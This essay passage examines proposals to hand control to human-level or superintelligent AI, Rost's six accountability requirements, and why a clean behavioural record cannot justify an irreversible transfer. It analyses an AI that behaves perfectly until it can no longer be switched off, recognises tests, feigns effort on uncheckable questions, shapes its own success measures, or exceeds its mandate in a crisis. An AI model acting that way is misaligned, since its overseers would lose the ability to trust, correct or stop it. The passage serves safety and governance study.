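The most careful argument for handover does not involve superintelligence at first. Since at least 2024, some alignment researchers have wanted developers to stop at AI just capable enough to replace the best human experts. People would then defer to it on what to do next, including on questions where they cannot check its answers. Such a system would need to

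- outperform top experts overall, ideally through speed and knowledge rather than by being much cleverer;
- be at least as trustworthy as a well-regarded person, in its judgement as well as its aims;
- make a real effort on questions whose answers nobody can check, including philosophical ones.

The last requirement goes far beyond an absence of sabotage. Suppose a government asks the system whether copies of a human mind should be able to vote. Even with no hostile aims, the system might produce a polished essay that merely repeats what its trainers liked to hear. Nobody could tell from reading it that the system had not tried to find the right answer.

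These researchers argue against another plan, in which developers solve alignment, governments take command, and AI keeps getting stronger. They expect that plan to lead straight to superintelligence, because whoever is in command will want the strongest system available. They think most of the danger comes from AI far beyond human ability, and that people have a much better chance of checking a system about as clever as themselves. Instead of building its successor, a trusted system could recommend a longer delay or a different kind of AI, or do the equivalent of decades of human research on alignment.

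Advocates do not consider this safe. One guessed that roughly human-level AI would carry a risk of about 25% if developers took only token precautions. Advocates also want at least three years in which competition does not force anyone to go further, with the United States and its allies enforcing the limit. Critics doubt that the American government could enforce it worldwide. Another objection is that an AI can follow instructions perfectly and still have no basis for deciding what to do when people stop giving them.

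The argument works well against continued scaling but is less convincing as a reason for people to give up the final say. If governments can hold AI at human level for three years, people could spend those years taking its advice and making decisions themselves. They would decide more slowly and sometimes worse, but they could change their minds.

### Can people hold a superintelligence to account?

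In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do its job. It has authority over one field, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. People can override or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost, who directs an institute that studies such arrangements, judges this one by six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and illustrates each with an existing institution.

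| Requirement | A human example | What goes wrong with superintelligence | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A diligent citizen can follow a judge's long opinion | No human mind may be able to follow the reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Legislators question central bankers and can replace them | Overseers cannot judge the answers | Technical progress |
| Correction | Roman dictators held office for at most six months | The AI has to accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, perhaps |
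| Non-domination | EU states can contest the European Commission's acts | Nobody can contest the AI effectively | New political theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments can object to EU proposals | Good results bring the AI more and more tasks | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Several bodies supervise banks | One failure affects everything the AI runs | Better institutions |

Accountability has three parts: an institution discloses what it does, answers for it, and faces consequences if it does badly. A central bank can be fairly secretive and still be accountable, because legislators' own economists can see whether inflation is on target and governments can appoint a new governor. Rost argues that these checks fail together when overseers can no longer judge performance for themselves, much as AI monitors built on similar models tend to miss the same violations.

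The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The remedy for domination by human institutions is to reform them or replace their officials. Rost points out that this does not help when the power comes from a gap in ability, because a committee with the legal right to overrule a superintelligence may be unable to do so.

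People could instead judge the AI by its results, as they judge a central bank. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but he warns that the AI may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it, and that it may understand the measures of its success well enough to shape them.

Rost took his requirements from theories of democracy among people, so it may be unsurprising that a superhuman AI ruler fails them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because much of the failure follows from his definition of the AI as exceeding people in nearly everything relevant. He accepts that if better tools could make the AI's reasoning understandable, legitimacy would become an engineering problem. He also considers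 a single AI, whereas several that check one another might do better.

Part of this argument does not apply to the advocates of deference, because they choose AI close to the human level. But they want people to defer to AI on questions whose answers humans cannot check, and Rost's checks fail in those cases whatever the AI's general ability.

### A transfer without a rollback

Unlike every earlier phase, a handover of control cannot be reversed. The evidence for it would have to come from phases in which people could still take back control, and may be worthless for deciding whether to give it up permanently.

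Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that an AI is untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy AI would make a revealing error in one decision in a thousand, its chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without one is about 5%. After such a record, the probability that the AI is untrustworthy falls from 10% to about 0.5%:

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055.

Suppose that an untrustworthy AI would behave perfectly until people could no longer switch it off. Until then, its record would certainly be clean, just like a trustworthy AI's. The 0.05 becomes 1, and the probability stays at 10% even after a million decisions. Testers could try to convince the AI that the transfer had already happened, but a capable model may recognise the test.

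The evidence would therefore have to come from something other than behaviour, perhaps from a reliable way to read a model's aims from its weights. A safety case could use such evidence, but nobody can yet make one for AI of this kind.

It is also not always obvious when a transfer of control has become permanent. Rost describes three ways in which a limited mandate can grow: legislatures delegate more because the AI does well, the AI exceeds its powers in a crisis and people approve afterwards, or the boundary between two fields is unclear. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, though Rome's dictators show that a temporary grant of power can work. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he had to live among people who expected him to resign.

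People can make a transfer of control to AI easier to undo by practising the work themselves. A country that lets AI run its electricity grid could have human engineers run it for a week each year, and return some of the work to them if they fail. This would be expensive and would probably cause some power cuts. Without this practice, the right to take back control could become a formality within a generation, as the last engineers who had run the grid retired.

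### Who would hold permanent human control?

A decision to keep people in control of AI forever may also be impossible to reverse. In practice, particular governments and companies would hold that control. Rulers have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, who can refuse to obey. Perfectly obedient AI could replace them all, letting a dictator stay in power through any strike or mutiny. A dynasty could then preserve its founder's prejudices for centuries, just as slavery might never have been abolished if the slaveholders of 1800 had owned such machines.

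Defenders of human control recognise the danger of concentrated power. In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI considers a future with widely distributed power safer than one in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold it. *Engineering the future* proposes publicly owned AI, a fund that pays citizens dividends from AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Aguirre is wary of distributing power by publishing models' weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

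But entrenchment is a poor argument for handover. Somebody has to train the AI that takes over, and a dictator could train it to share his views and keep ruling long after he would have died. Entrenchment is a much better argument that a framework must also limit the people who hold the controls. They could serve fixed terms and answer to courts, and no one person should be able to command every copy of a system. Developers could also train AI to refuse an order to cancel an election or fire on a crowd, as a decent officer would. Such a refusal limits the commander's power without giving the AI any authority to govern.
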